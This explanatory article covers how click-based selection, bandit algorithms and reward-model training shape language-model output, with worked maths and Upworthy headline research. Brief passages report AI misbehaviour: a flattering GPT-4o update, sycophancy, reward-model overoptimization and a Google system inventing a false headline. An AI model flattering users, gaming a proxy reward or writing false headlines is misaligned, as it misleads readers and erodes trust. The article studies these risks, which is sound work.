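# How Selecting Text by Clicks and User Reactions Shapes Language Models

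## What does it mean to select a model's text by clicks?

Selecting text by clicks means preparing several versions of a text, showing them to users and keeping the version that gets the most clicks. News sites and advertisers did this with human writing for years before they had language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text. A model can easily write as many versions as an operator wants to test, and some systems then use the clicks to help train the model.

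Suppose a language model writes five headlines for a news site's article about a burst water main. The site's software shows them to different visitors and counts the clicks on each. By the afternoon one headline is getting most of the traffic, and by evening it is the only one still shown. Several thousand readers chose it through their clicks, most without knowing it, and no editor compared the five.

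Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, put such a system on a commercial feed with more than 100 million daily users. *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes a set of headlines in one pass and software that then tests them against the editors' original. Chartbeat sells newsrooms a similar tool. Its *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement* covers tests from January to June 2025 in which editors had included machine-written suggestions. The suggestions won 27 percent of the time and the original headlines 26 percent, but Chartbeat's count depends on editors flagging which headlines came from a model.

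### Clicks, tests and bandits

The five headlines are the candidates for selection. A headline's click-through rate is the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site shows it, so 20 clicks from 1,000 views is 2 percent. A conversion is a further action that the operator wants, such as a purchase or a subscription. Engagement covers all measured activity, including reactions, time spent and return visits. Each of these is a proxy metric, a measurable substitute for something that the operator or the reader cares about but nobody can easily count, such as whether the article was worth reading. Whichever metric the operator picks, selecting by it creates a selection pressure, which tends to make some traits of the text more common.

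The simplest way to choose is an A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares a metric. According to *A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019), Yahoo's front page once tested headlines this way, giving each an equal share of traffic for a set period and then sending all later traffic to the winner. The equal split loses clicks during the test. If one of five headlines has a true click-through rate of 2 percent and the other four have 1 percent, 10,000 views shared equally would bring 120 clicks, while showing only the best headline would bring 200.

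A bandit is an algorithm that reduces this loss by shifting traffic toward better-performing versions while the test is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts must divide her coins between trying them all and playing the one that has paid best so far.

### Thompson sampling, step by step

The bandit that the Baidu team uses for new headlines is Thompson sampling, which Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, trace to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials. For every headline the algorithm keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the plausibility of each possible click-through rate between 0 and 1. The curve has two parameters:

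α = 1 + clicks, β = 1 + views − clicks.

The Beta distribution has mean α / (α + β) and narrows as views accumulate. Before anyone has seen a headline, the distribution is Beta(1, 1), which is flat, so every click-through rate is equally plausible. For each new reader, the algorithm does the following.

1. It draws one random value from each headline's distribution.
2. It shows the headline with the highest draw.
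3. If the reader clicks, it adds 1 to that headline's α. If not, it adds 1 to β. The other headlines keep their parameters.

The first three readers of the water-main article might go like this, with invented draws for headlines A to E.

| Reader | Draws (A, B, C, D, E) | Shown | Click? | New distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 0.81, 0.17, 0.66, 0.30 | B | No | B: Beta(1, 2), mean 0.33 |
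| 2 | 0.58, 0.22, 0.35, 0.91, 0.47 | D | Yes | D: Beta(2, 1), mean 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.39, 0.45, 0.12, 0.74, 0.63 | D | No | D: Beta(2, 2), mean 0.50 |

Three readers provide very little evidence. Suppose that some hours later D has 20 clicks from 1,000 views, B has 10 from 1,000 and C has 1 from 100. D now has Beta(21, 981) and B has Beta(11, 991). Both curves are narrow, and a draw for B beats a draw for D less than 4 percent of the time. C has the same observed click-through rate as B, 1 percent, but it has fewer views, so its curve, Beta(2, 100), is wide enough that a draw for C beats a draw for D almost 40 percent of the time. The site therefore rarely shows B but keeps showing C until more views give a clearer estimate of its click-through rate.

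In general, a headline's share of the traffic equals the current probability that it is the best of the set. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology* gives the example of three headlines with a 50, 30 and 20 percent chance of winning, which the software shows in those proportions. The randomness matters because, as Russo and colleagues point out, an algorithm that always shows the current leader can get stuck. If a mediocre option happens to succeed on its first two trials, it can keep the lead, and the algorithm never tries the better ones.

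With K headlines and T views, *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) bounds the method's expected loss, compared with always showing the best headline, at the order of √(KT ln T). The loss per view therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows, whereas under an equal split it stays the same for as long as the split lasts. The result assumes that each headline's click-through rate stays fixed, which is doubtful for news. At Yahoo, the rates changed after the test ended. In simulations on Yahoo's data, Thompson sampling with batched updates still earned 3.69 percent more clicks than the test-then-commit routine.

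A fixed A/B test shows every version often enough for a fair estimate, while a bandit gives the losing versions few views, so an editor learns less from it about how much worse a headline was, or why. Pure Thompson sampling may also run for a very long time when two headlines are about equally good, so operators add stopping rules. The Baidu system gives each headline a minimum number of views, then drops it or fixes it as the winner once the comparison with the original title is sufficiently certain or the headline reaches a cap on views. After this phase, a separate model picks headlines for individual users based on their profiles and interests.

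### LOLA: joining a model's predictions to a bandit

A bandit begins with no information about the candidates, and it has little time to learn because news goes stale within a day or two. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) was an early attempt to supply that information with a language model. It trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to predict click-through rates from past headline tests at the publisher Upworthy. On its own, the model picked the best headline in 46.86 percent of new tests, against 33.02 percent for random guessing. That was too weak to replace testing, but it gave the bandit a useful head start. The result is now weak evidence about how well stronger models would do.

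LOLA (the name stands for "LLM-Assisted Online Learning Algorithm") treats each prediction as if it came from 1,000 imaginary views. A predicted click-through rate of 2 percent enters the count as 20 imaginary clicks. By default the bandit is not Thompson sampling but a relative called Upper Confidence Bound, or UCB, which gives each headline a score and shows the highest:

score = observed click-through rate + a√(ln t / n),

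where n is the number of views the headline has had, t is the number for all headlines together, and a is a constant that sets how much the algorithm explores. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as views come in.

LOLA computes this score twice, once from real clicks alone and once with the imaginary views mixed in, and uses the lower of the two. Suppose the model predicts a 2 percent click rate for a headline that then gets 5 clicks from its first 500 views, in a test with 2,500 views overall. With a = 0.08, the value Ye and colleagues chose, the score is about 2.2 percent with the imaginary views and about 2.0 percent without them, so LOLA uses the score without them. This rule keeps imaginary clicks from inflating an overrated headline's score for too long.

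LOLA's advantage was largest when traffic was scarce. At 50 views per headline, it earned 8.69 percent more clicks than running an A/B test and then committing to the winner, and 6.95 percent more than plain UCB. At 1,000 views per headline, the margins fell to 5.08 and 2.23 percent. The clicks were simulated from the headlines' historical averages, and people had written every headline. Ye and colleagues suggested that a model could also write the candidates, as the Baidu system does. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) lists later methods that go further, with a model redefining the options themselves as users' preferences drift.

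### Three levels of selection

During LOLA's test, clicks changed only which headline readers saw. The language model stayed the same. Other systems use clicks to make larger decisions, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

The first level is text selection, which means choosing the text a user sees. The five-headline case and LOLA are both examples. If the site switches off the bandit, the model keeps writing the same kinds of headlines as before.

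The second level is version selection, in which a company compares whole models, or the same model under different system prompts (standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message), and releases the one with better results. Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison on live traffic. A generator trained to imitate headlines with high click-through rates did 1.50 percent worse than the original headlines. With a bandit choosing among its candidates, the same generator did 1.37 percent better, and the full system did 2.57 percent better. Version selection only chooses among models and prompts that already exist, but it can expose every user to very different behaviour at once, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI released a flattering update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it.

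Training selection, the third level, determines which outputs a model learns to produce. It happens during post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. This is the only level at which users' reactions directly change the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

The Baidu system does this through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict a score and then guides the training of the first. Chen and colleagues took 8 million pairs of headlines from their logs, each pair made up of one headline with a clearly higher click-through rate than the other. The reward model assigns each headline a number r, and training adjusts it so that the formula

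P(headline 1 beats headline 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

fits the logged results. A lead of one point in r corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning. The generator then produces several sets of headlines for the same article. Training scores each set, partly by predicted clicks and partly by other measures such as faithfulness to the article and variety, and makes sets that score above the group's average more likely in future.

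Under text selection, a reader's click on the water-main story affects only that story, but under training selection it can also change how the model writes about an election or a drug trial next month, on pages that no reader has yet tested. The lower levels can have a similar effect more slowly, if a winning text goes online and someone later collects it as training data.

### What a click records

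At every level, selection starts from a record of whether a user clicked. Readers decide whether to click a headline before they see the article, so a click reflects what the headline led them to expect and doesn't measure whether the article met that expectation.

Three headlines for the burst main could attract clicks for different reasons. "Boil tap water in the eastern district until Friday" attracts them because residents need the details. "One district should not drink its water tonight" makes readers curious by leaving out which district. "City water supply poisoned" attracts clicks with a false claim. Each click adds 1 to α whatever the reason for it, so the Beta distribution can't show whether a headline was useful, intriguing or deceptive. Clicks made out of curiosity are the hardest to judge, because the reader may be glad to have clicked or may feel cheated.

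Some machine-written headlines have already been false. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* describes an Ars Technica article whose headline warned readers not to expect Valve's Steam Machine to be priced like a games console. Google's software replaced that headline with "Steam Machine price revealed", though the article revealed no price.

Google's guidance for publishers on Discover, its feed of recommended articles, separates several of these tactics. In an earlier version, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Discover Help Document Updated With E-A-T Mentions & More* reproduces, Google warns against misleading or exaggerated details, withholding information that readers need to understand the subject, and "catering to morbid curiosity, titillation, or outrage". Sensationalism here means wording that raises alarm, outrage or curiosity beyond what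 the content supports, so an alarming headline about an alarming event does not qualify. Identifying sensationalism therefore requires comparing the headline with the article, and a click count does not include that comparison.

Operators know this and often add a second measurement. Chartbeat combines click-through rate with data on whether people go on to read, to discourage clickbait. Chen and colleagues report that time spent rose by 0.87 percent along with clicks, and take this as a sign that their headlines were not just clickbait. This is some evidence, since readers who feel tricked often leave quickly. But time spent is a proxy too, because someone searching an article for a price that is not there also spends time on it.

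A chatbot's reply has no headline, and the reactions a company can count are mostly ratings, continued conversation and return visits. The corresponding worry is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular narrower definition, in which a model favors responses that fit the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That definition covers agreement but leaves out praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) argues for treating the two separately, since a model can call a business plan brilliant without endorsing its forecasts, or endorse the forecasts without praising the plan. Researchers have not yet settled on a way to measure sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five approaches in use and noted that the research did not examine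 how people perceive the replies. A thumbs-up, like a click, is ambiguous. It may mean that the answer was correct or merely welcome, and a user who does not know the correct answer may be unable to tell the difference.

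## How much can one round of selection change the output?

One round of selection can more than triple the share of sensational headlines that readers see without changing the model that writes them. Suppose a model writes a sensational headline 20 percent of the time, and any sensational headline gets more clicks than any plain one. The model writes five candidates per article, and the site shows the one that gets the most clicks. A plain headline can win only if all five are plain, which happens with probability 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Readers see a sensational headline on the other 67 percent of articles.

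With ten candidates the share rises to 89 percent, and with twenty to 99 percent. Rare traits gain less in absolute terms. If 1 percent of the model's headlines contain a false claim and those always win, choosing from five raises the share to about 5 percent. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that selection only returns texts the model already produces, so finding a rare one depends on how rare it is and how many candidates the operator draws. Repeated rounds with retraining can change the output more, because retraining also changes what the model writes before selection.

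The 67 percent figure assumes that the model writes each candidate independently. If the five candidates were near-copies of one headline, the share of sensational headlines shown to readers would stay at 20 percent, because there would be nothing to choose between. If every set of five contained exactly one sensational headline, the model's overall rate would still be 20 percent, but readers would see a sensational headline every time. This matters for systems like Baidu's, which writes its candidates as a set and trains the model to vary them.

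### The selected distribution and its distance from the original

Researchers call this procedure best-of-N sampling. The model's original distribution gives the probability that it writes each possible text, and the selected distribution gives the probability that each text wins. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the selected distribution for N independent candidates with no tied scores:

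P_N(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Here F(y) is the probability that a random candidate scores no higher than text y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that all N candidates score at or below y. Subtracting the chance that they all score below it leaves the chance that y is the best. For the sensational headlines as a group, F is 1 and F⁻ is 0.8, which gives 1 − 0.8^5 again. The formula also implies that selection can make a text at most N times as likely as before.

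The usual measure of how far selection has moved the output is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

D = Σ P_N(y) ln [P_N(y) / P(y)] ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N,

where P is the original distribution. For each text, the logarithm records how many times more or less likely selection made it, and the sum averages this over the texts that win. A divergence of zero means that selection changed nothing. The unit is the nat.

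For five candidates the bound is 0.81 nats, and for ten it is 1.40. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, if an operator discards every output outside some set, the divergence is −ln of the set's original probability. A divergence of 0.81 nats is therefore like keeping 45 percent of what the model would write, and 1.40 nats is like keeping a quarter. The bound is lower than ln N because the best of N candidates does not always come from the top 1/N of the distribution. With five candidates, about a third of the time none comes from the top fifth.

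The bound can be larger than the actual divergence, though earlier work treated the two as equal. Beirami and colleagues showed this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most show the better output every time, a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many candidates the operator draws, while the bound keeps growing with N. The divergence in the headline example is also below its bound. If the choice among sensational headlines is random, the move from 20 to 67 percent is a divergence of only 0.52 nats, so a small divergence can include a large change in the one trait an editor cares about.

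### When the click advantage is small or inconsistent

Sensational headlines do not always win, so it is more realistic to assume that click scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that sensational headlines score somewhat higher on average. The table shows their advantage in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, and again assumes five candidates and an original share of 20 percent.

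| Average advantage (standard deviations) | Chance that a sensational headline beats a plain one | Sensational share of winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 30% |
| 1 | 76% | 41% |
| 2 | 92% | 57% |
| Always wins | 100% | 67% |

The advantage may also differ between articles. If sensational headlines always win on half of the articles and always lose on the other half, their share of the winners is about 34 percent, still well above 20 percent. This happens because a minority trait has more room to rise than to fall, so their share climbs by 47 points on the articles where they win but can drop by only 20 points on the rest. They would have to lose on about 70 percent of articles before selection stopped increasing their share.

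Variability helps a trait in a similar way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats best-of-N as a contest between the upper tails of the scores for correct and incorrect answers. Averages matter less because only the top candidate is selected. If sensational headlines get the same clicks as plain ones on average but vary twice as much, their share of the winners rises from 20 to about 29 percent. An editor who compared only the averages would miss this advantage.

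### What happens to quality

Quality is a matter of degree, so it needs a slightly different calculation. Each candidate has a click score and a quality score, where quality is whatever the operator would measure with unlimited time, such as accuracy or usefulness to the reader. If the two scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ (between −1 and 1), a candidate whose click score is c standard deviations above average has an expected quality score ρc standard deviations above average.

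The best of ten normal draws lies 1.54 standard deviations above average, a value that follows from the exact integral Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*. Choosing the best of ten on clicks therefore gives

expected change in quality = 1.54 × ρ standard deviations.

If the correlation between clicks and quality is 0.3, quality rises by 0.46 standard deviations, to about the 68th percentile of the model's headlines. An editor who could select on quality directly would raise it by the full 1.54 standard deviations, to the 94th percentile. If the correlation is −0.2, quality falls by 0.31 standard deviations, to about the 38th percentile. Clicks rise by the same amount whether the correlation is 0.3 or −0.2, so an editor can't tell from the test results alone whether quality rose or fell.

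Selecting by clicks improves headlines only if clicks correlate with quality among candidates for the same article. If the most-clicked of five headlines for a story is usually the least accurate, selection won't improve accuracy, even though good stories may well attract more readers across a whole site.

Adding candidates brings diminishing returns. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the expected best of N normal draws is at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean and approaches that value as N grows. On average, the best of 5 is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.24 above. Going from one candidate to five therefore adds more to the effect of clicks on quality, good or bad, than going from 100 to 1,000.

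### Noisy tests select more weakly

These calculations treat the site as if it knew each headline's true click-through rate. In practice it has a limited number of views, and chance can easily hide a small difference. Statisticians describe a test by its power, which *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Monte Carlo Simulations in A/B Testing* (2024) defines as the share of cases in which the test detects an effect that is really there. The significance level is the share of cases in which it reports an effect when there is none. For 80 percent power at 5 percent significance, each version needs roughly

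n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

views, where p₁ and p₂ are the true click-through rates. Telling 2.0 percent from 2.2 percent takes about 80,000 views per version.

Few headline tests get that much traffic. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) collects 32,487 tests that Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. The versions averaged about 3,600 views each, with a click-through rate of about 1.5 percent. Upworthy did not calculate statistical power in advance, and its editors stopped a test when they felt they had seen enough.

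With 3,600 views per version, a test of click rates of 2.0 against 2.2 percent has a power of only 9 percent. The better headline still finishes ahead 72 percent of the time, so a site that simply picks the leader gains something from the test, but the selection is weaker than with more views. Suppose every sensational headline has a true click rate of 2.2 percent and every plain one 2.0 percent. With 80,000 views per version, choosing from five headlines raises the sensational share from 20 to about 67 percent, almost as if the site knew the true rates. With 3,600 views, the share reaches only about 38 percent.

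Noise shrinks the effect on quality too. If true click-through rates vary among the candidates with standard deviation σ, and chance adds an error with standard deviation τ, the change in quality from the best of ten becomes

1.54 × ρ × σ / √(σ² + τ²).

If the candidates' true rates average 2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and each candidate gets 3,600 views, τ is about 0.23 points and the last factor is 0.65. A correlation of 0.3 then improves quality by 0.30 standard deviations instead of 0.46, and a correlation of −0.2 lowers it by 0.20 instead of 0.31. Poor measurement therefore reduces both the gain from a good proxy and the damage from a bad one.

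This limits how much a site can gain in practice by generating more candidates. A site with 36,000 views can test ten of these headlines with 3,600 views each, and the winner's true click-through rate will be about 1.0 standard deviation above average. If a model writes 100 candidates and the site splits the same traffic evenly, each gets 360 views and the winner's advantage falls to about 0.66 standard deviations. A bandit algorithm would send fewer views to weak headlines than an even split, but it cannot remove the limit. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a related result for reward models. In its model, the possible gain grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller, so drawing more candidates without collecting more feedback eventually stops helping.

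### The winner's curse

A noisy test also makes the winner look better than it is. If five headlines all have a true click-through rate of 2.0 percent and each gets 3,600 views, the leader will show about 2.27 percent on average, purely by chance. The editor sees a clear winner, but its click-through rate falls back to about 2.0 percent once the site shows it to everyone.

This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) distinguish this overestimate from regret, the loss from picking a version that is not truly the best. Choosing among the five identical headlines produces a large overestimate but no regret, because all five are equally good. Berman and colleagues also found that correcting the estimate does not help with the choice. Picking the version with the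 highest measured average kept regret lowest.

Waiting for statistical significance can make the overestimate worse. At 3,600 views per version, a difference must reach about 0.66 percentage points to be significant. That is more than three times the true difference between 2.0 and 2.2 percent, so any significant result is a large exaggeration. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin of a study with 6 percent power. The significant results in that simulation exaggerated the true effect 9.7 times on average, and 24 percent of them pointed in the wrong direction. Testing many changes at once adds false winners. In simulations for *Ranking by Lifts* (2024), where 80 percent of the changes made no real difference, up to half of the declared winners were false without correction for the number of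 tests.

A standard remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026), a study of A/B tests at Amazon, gives the shrinkage factor as σ² / (σ² + τ²), the share of the variation in test results that reflects real differences. For the headlines with 3,600 views, the factor is 0.42, so a headline that scored 0.5 points above average is probably only about 0.2 points better. When every version has the same number of views, shrinking does not change which one wins, but it gives the editor a more realistic estimate of how good the winner is.

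### Goodhart's law

More traffic reduces chance error, but it cannot close the gap between clicks and quality. Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen to such a gap under selection. According to Goodhart (2006), a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it as a means of control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) traces the statement to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy and separates four mechanisms that now share the name.

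Regressional Goodhart is the mildest kind and, according to Manheim and Garrabrant, unavoidable. Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. If clicks correlate positively with quality, the headline with the most clicks is probably better than average, but some of its clicks probably came from something other than quality. When that something is chance, the effect is called the winner's curse. With normally distributed scores and a positive correlation, regressional Goodhart makes the winner worse than its score suggests, but it never makes stronger selection harmful.

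Selection can become harmful through extremal Goodhart, in which it reaches a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a specific and surprising detail in an ordinary headline may attract clicks because the article contains something worth knowing, but in the most-clicked headlines out of a thousand candidates, the model may have made the detail up. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors in the proxy produce only a weak effect, whereas errors with a heavy enough tail, in which extreme values are much more common, can make proxy and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

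Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a reversal. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and used the smaller ones to pick the best of up to 60,000 answers. The large model's score followed

R = d(α − βd), with d = √D,

where α and β are constants fitted to the results and D is the divergence. True quality, as the large model scored it, rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even as the smaller model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They give answer length as an example, since a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep favouring length after it has stopped helping.

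In OpenAI's experience with tasks such as summarization, training could move a model about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need about 60,000 candidates to go that far, so choosing among five or ten headlines involves far less selection. However, those figures come from reward models trained on people's judgments of quality, and clicks may be a worse proxy from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that true quality can follow four paths as selection gets stronger: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning. If the correlation between clicks and quality is −0.2, choosing between even two candidates by clicks lowers quality on average.

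Causal and adversarial Goodhart require someone to act on the metric, not just choose among existing texts. In the causal form, an editor notices that headlines with numbers do well and adds numbers to all of them, although the earlier ones did well because their stories contained real data. In the adversarial form, people with their own goals respond to the metric. Kessler describes a mild case. When a company credits product teams with the raw measured gains of their winning tests, they benefit from running many small, noisy tests, because some will look like large successes by luck. Cheaper testing, including through AI, strengthens that incentive. In 2024 one part of Amazon began crediting teams with shrunken estimates instead. The number of tests fell by about 15 percent, the typical error fell by more than 30 percent, and the ratio of real differences to noise more than doubled. Amazon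 changed its launch criteria at the same time, so the new scoring may not explain the whole improvement.

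## Which kinds of wording do clicks reward?

Clicks tend to favour negative wording and simple wording, but only slightly and not on every site. The best evidence comes from tests of human-written headlines. These tests show what selection by clicks favours before anyone trains a model on the results.

### The Upworthy archive

Much of that evidence comes from Upworthy, an American site that repackaged videos and stories about social issues to spread them on social media. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes one of the site's early successes. A video's plain caption gave the speaker's name and his subject, family. Upworthy's founders replaced it with "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views.

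That total doesn't show how much the new caption helped, because nobody knows how many people would have watched under the old one. Upworthy later ran tests that could measure this kind of effect. For each article, editors prepared several packages, each with a headline and an image. When a reader loaded a page, the site's software showed one package at random and recorded whether the reader clicked on it. Matias and colleagues assembled these tests into an archive of about 151,000 packages, 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. Researchers have since used the archive to train models, including one built at Yale that writes headlines.

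Random assignment matters because some stories attract more readers than others. A plane crash gets a negative headline and a large audience, so anyone who compared headlines across stories would credit the word "crash" with clicks that the event attracted. Within one Upworthy test, every version led to the same story and Upworthy randomly chose which one each reader saw, so a consistent difference in clicks must come from the package.

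However, randomizing packages does not isolate the effect of single words. Upworthy's editors usually rewrote the whole headline, so two versions might differ in length, tone and pronouns at once. Researchers use regression to estimate the effect of one trait while holding the other measured traits fixed, but an unmeasured trait, such as humor, can still distort the estimate. The editors also tested only the headlines they expected to do best, with no plain version as a control, so the archive provides little evidence about how ordinary headlines would have done.

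Matias and colleagues later published a correction warning that randomization may also have failed in 7,004 tests, or 22 percent, all run between June 2013 and January 2014. According to the Upworthy Research Archive's *About the Archive*, the team checked six published studies with their authors and found that the problem did not materially affect any earlier finding.

### Negative words

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues counted positive and negative words in 53,699 headlines from 12,448 of the tests. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would lift the average click-through rate from 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent. A single test would need about 2.1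 million views per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a small difference. Robertson and colleagues could detect it because they pooled 205 million views.

According to *Headlines with a negative twist boost the consumption of online news* (2023), two groups working separately on the same archive got almost identical results, so the finding does not depend on one team's choices. The groups submitted their papers to the same journal in the same week and then merged them.

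Negative wording isn't necessarily sensational. The most common negative words in the sample were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", and a word count doesn't show whether the story justified them. Robertson and colleagues predicted that words linked to anger, fear and sadness would all increase clicks. Words linked to sadness did slightly, but fear words reduced clicks and the result for anger was inconclusive. Moral language also reduced clicks. In a further exploratory analysis, some blends of emotions, including outrage, were associated with more clicks. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which is public, than for clicking, which is private.

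Hostility towards other groups had a larger effect than negativity alone. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3 percent, and negative language combined with references to group identity raised it by 9.9 percent. Negativity about out-groups (groups the readers do not belong to) raised engagement by 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for negativity about the readers' own groups. The archive has no data on individual readers, so this comparison relies on assumptions about which groups Upworthy's audience identified with. If the estimate is right, an operator who selects by clicks has much more to gain from headlines that are hostile to out-groups than from headlines that are only negative.

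### How well do wording traits predict the winner?

Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, tested how well such traits predict which headline will win. The study was a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted its hypotheses and methods before the researchers saw the main data. They compared 24,333 pairs of headlines, each pair written for the same article and shown with the same image. A statistical model using eleven traits picked the winning headline 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Its accuracy was only 58 percent even among the pairs with the largest gaps in click-through rate.

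The table converts their estimates for the main traits into the chance that a headline with the trait beats an otherwise similar one without it.

| Trait | Chance of winning | Statistically clear? |
|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" or "my" | 56% | Yes |
| "He", "she" or "it" | 55% | Yes |
| Negative emotion word | 54% | Yes |
| "A" or "an" | 53% | Yes |
| Longer than the other headline | 52% | Yes |
| "You" | 51% | No |
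| Easier to read | 50% | No |
| Positive emotion word | 49% | No |
| "We" or "our" | 46% | Yes |

Pronouns mattered about as much as negativity, perhaps because "I" and "she" suggest a personal story. Gligorić and colleagues found no clear effect of positive words, although Robertson and colleagues found that they slightly reduced clicks in the same archive. Robertson and colleagues used a more sensitive method, which counted negative and positive words and measured how much clicks differed between headlines. Gligorić and colleagues recorded only whether a trait was present and which headline won.

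Established advice is also an unreliable guide to which wording gets clicks. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) used the Upworthy tests to check a broad range of psychological theories and industry tips. The wording cues affected clicks, but not always in the predicted direction. The theories often support opposite predictions. For example, Banerjee and Urminsky note in their 2021 draft that unfamiliar words make a message harder to process, which tends to put people off, but also make it more distinctive and easier to remember.

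### When curiosity gaps fail

Clickbait leaves out a key detail to create a curiosity gap, which is the difference between what a reader knows and what she would like to know. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias list nine earlier comparisons between such headlines and plain summaries. The curiosity headlines did better in two, the summaries did better in three, and the other four found no clear difference.

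Aubin Le Quéré and Matias thought the amount of missing information might explain the disagreement. They scored each headline's concreteness by averaging its words' ratings on a scale up to 5. "Tomato" is rated 5 and "idea" 1.62, while names of people and places automatically get 5. In the vaguest 9 percent of the 8,977 tests they analysed, more concrete headlines tended to get more clicks. In the most concrete 51 percent they tended to get fewer, and in the remaining tests concreteness made no clear difference.

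The effects were modest even at the extremes. In tests where the headlines were vaguest overall, the predicted click-through rate was 0.91 percent for a more concrete headline and 0.86 percent for a less concrete one. In tests where they were most concrete, the rates were 1.06 percent for the more concrete headline and 1.17 percent for the less concrete one. So a headline about a water main that omits the district's name might get more clicks than one that includes it, but "This changes everything" could get fewer than either.

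These results show that clickbait doesn't always win, but Upworthy's editors would still have gained more often by removing detail than by adding it, perhaps because their audience came to a site known for clickbait. *The curiosity effect* (Scacco and Muddiman, 2019) found that readers of nine local newspaper sites favoured summary headlines. Concreteness is also an imperfect measure of a curiosity gap. For example, the headline "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got" names concrete things but withholds the point of the video.

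### Simple wording

Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers (2024), in *Reading dies in complexity*, found that simpler headlines tended to get more clicks at both *The Washington Post* (7,371 tests) and Upworthy (22,664 tests). They measured simplicity with an index that combined common words, readable sentences, an informal style and a low character count. The correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055 at the *Post* and 0.022 at Upworthy, so simplicity accounted for about 0.3 percent of the variation at the *Post* and 0.05 percent at Upworthy.

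Shulman and colleagues also ran a survey experiment in which members of the public chose simple headlines more often than complex ones and remembered their wording better. Professional writers, many of them journalists, did not prefer the simple headlines, and they did no better than chance at guessing which of two *Post* headlines had won its test. Selecting headlines by clicks may correct for this, since editors who relied on their own taste could easily choose headlines that are harder to read than their audience would like.

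### Other sites and other readers

*Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) studied 140,918 headline tests that 293 news sites ran with Chartbeat's software between 2015 and 2020. Headlines did slightly better if they were negative, contained words of surprise, or used "here" or "this", as in "here's why". None of these traits correlated with success above about 0.05. Shorter headlines also did slightly better, whereas longer ones did better at Upworthy and character count made no clear difference at the *Post*.

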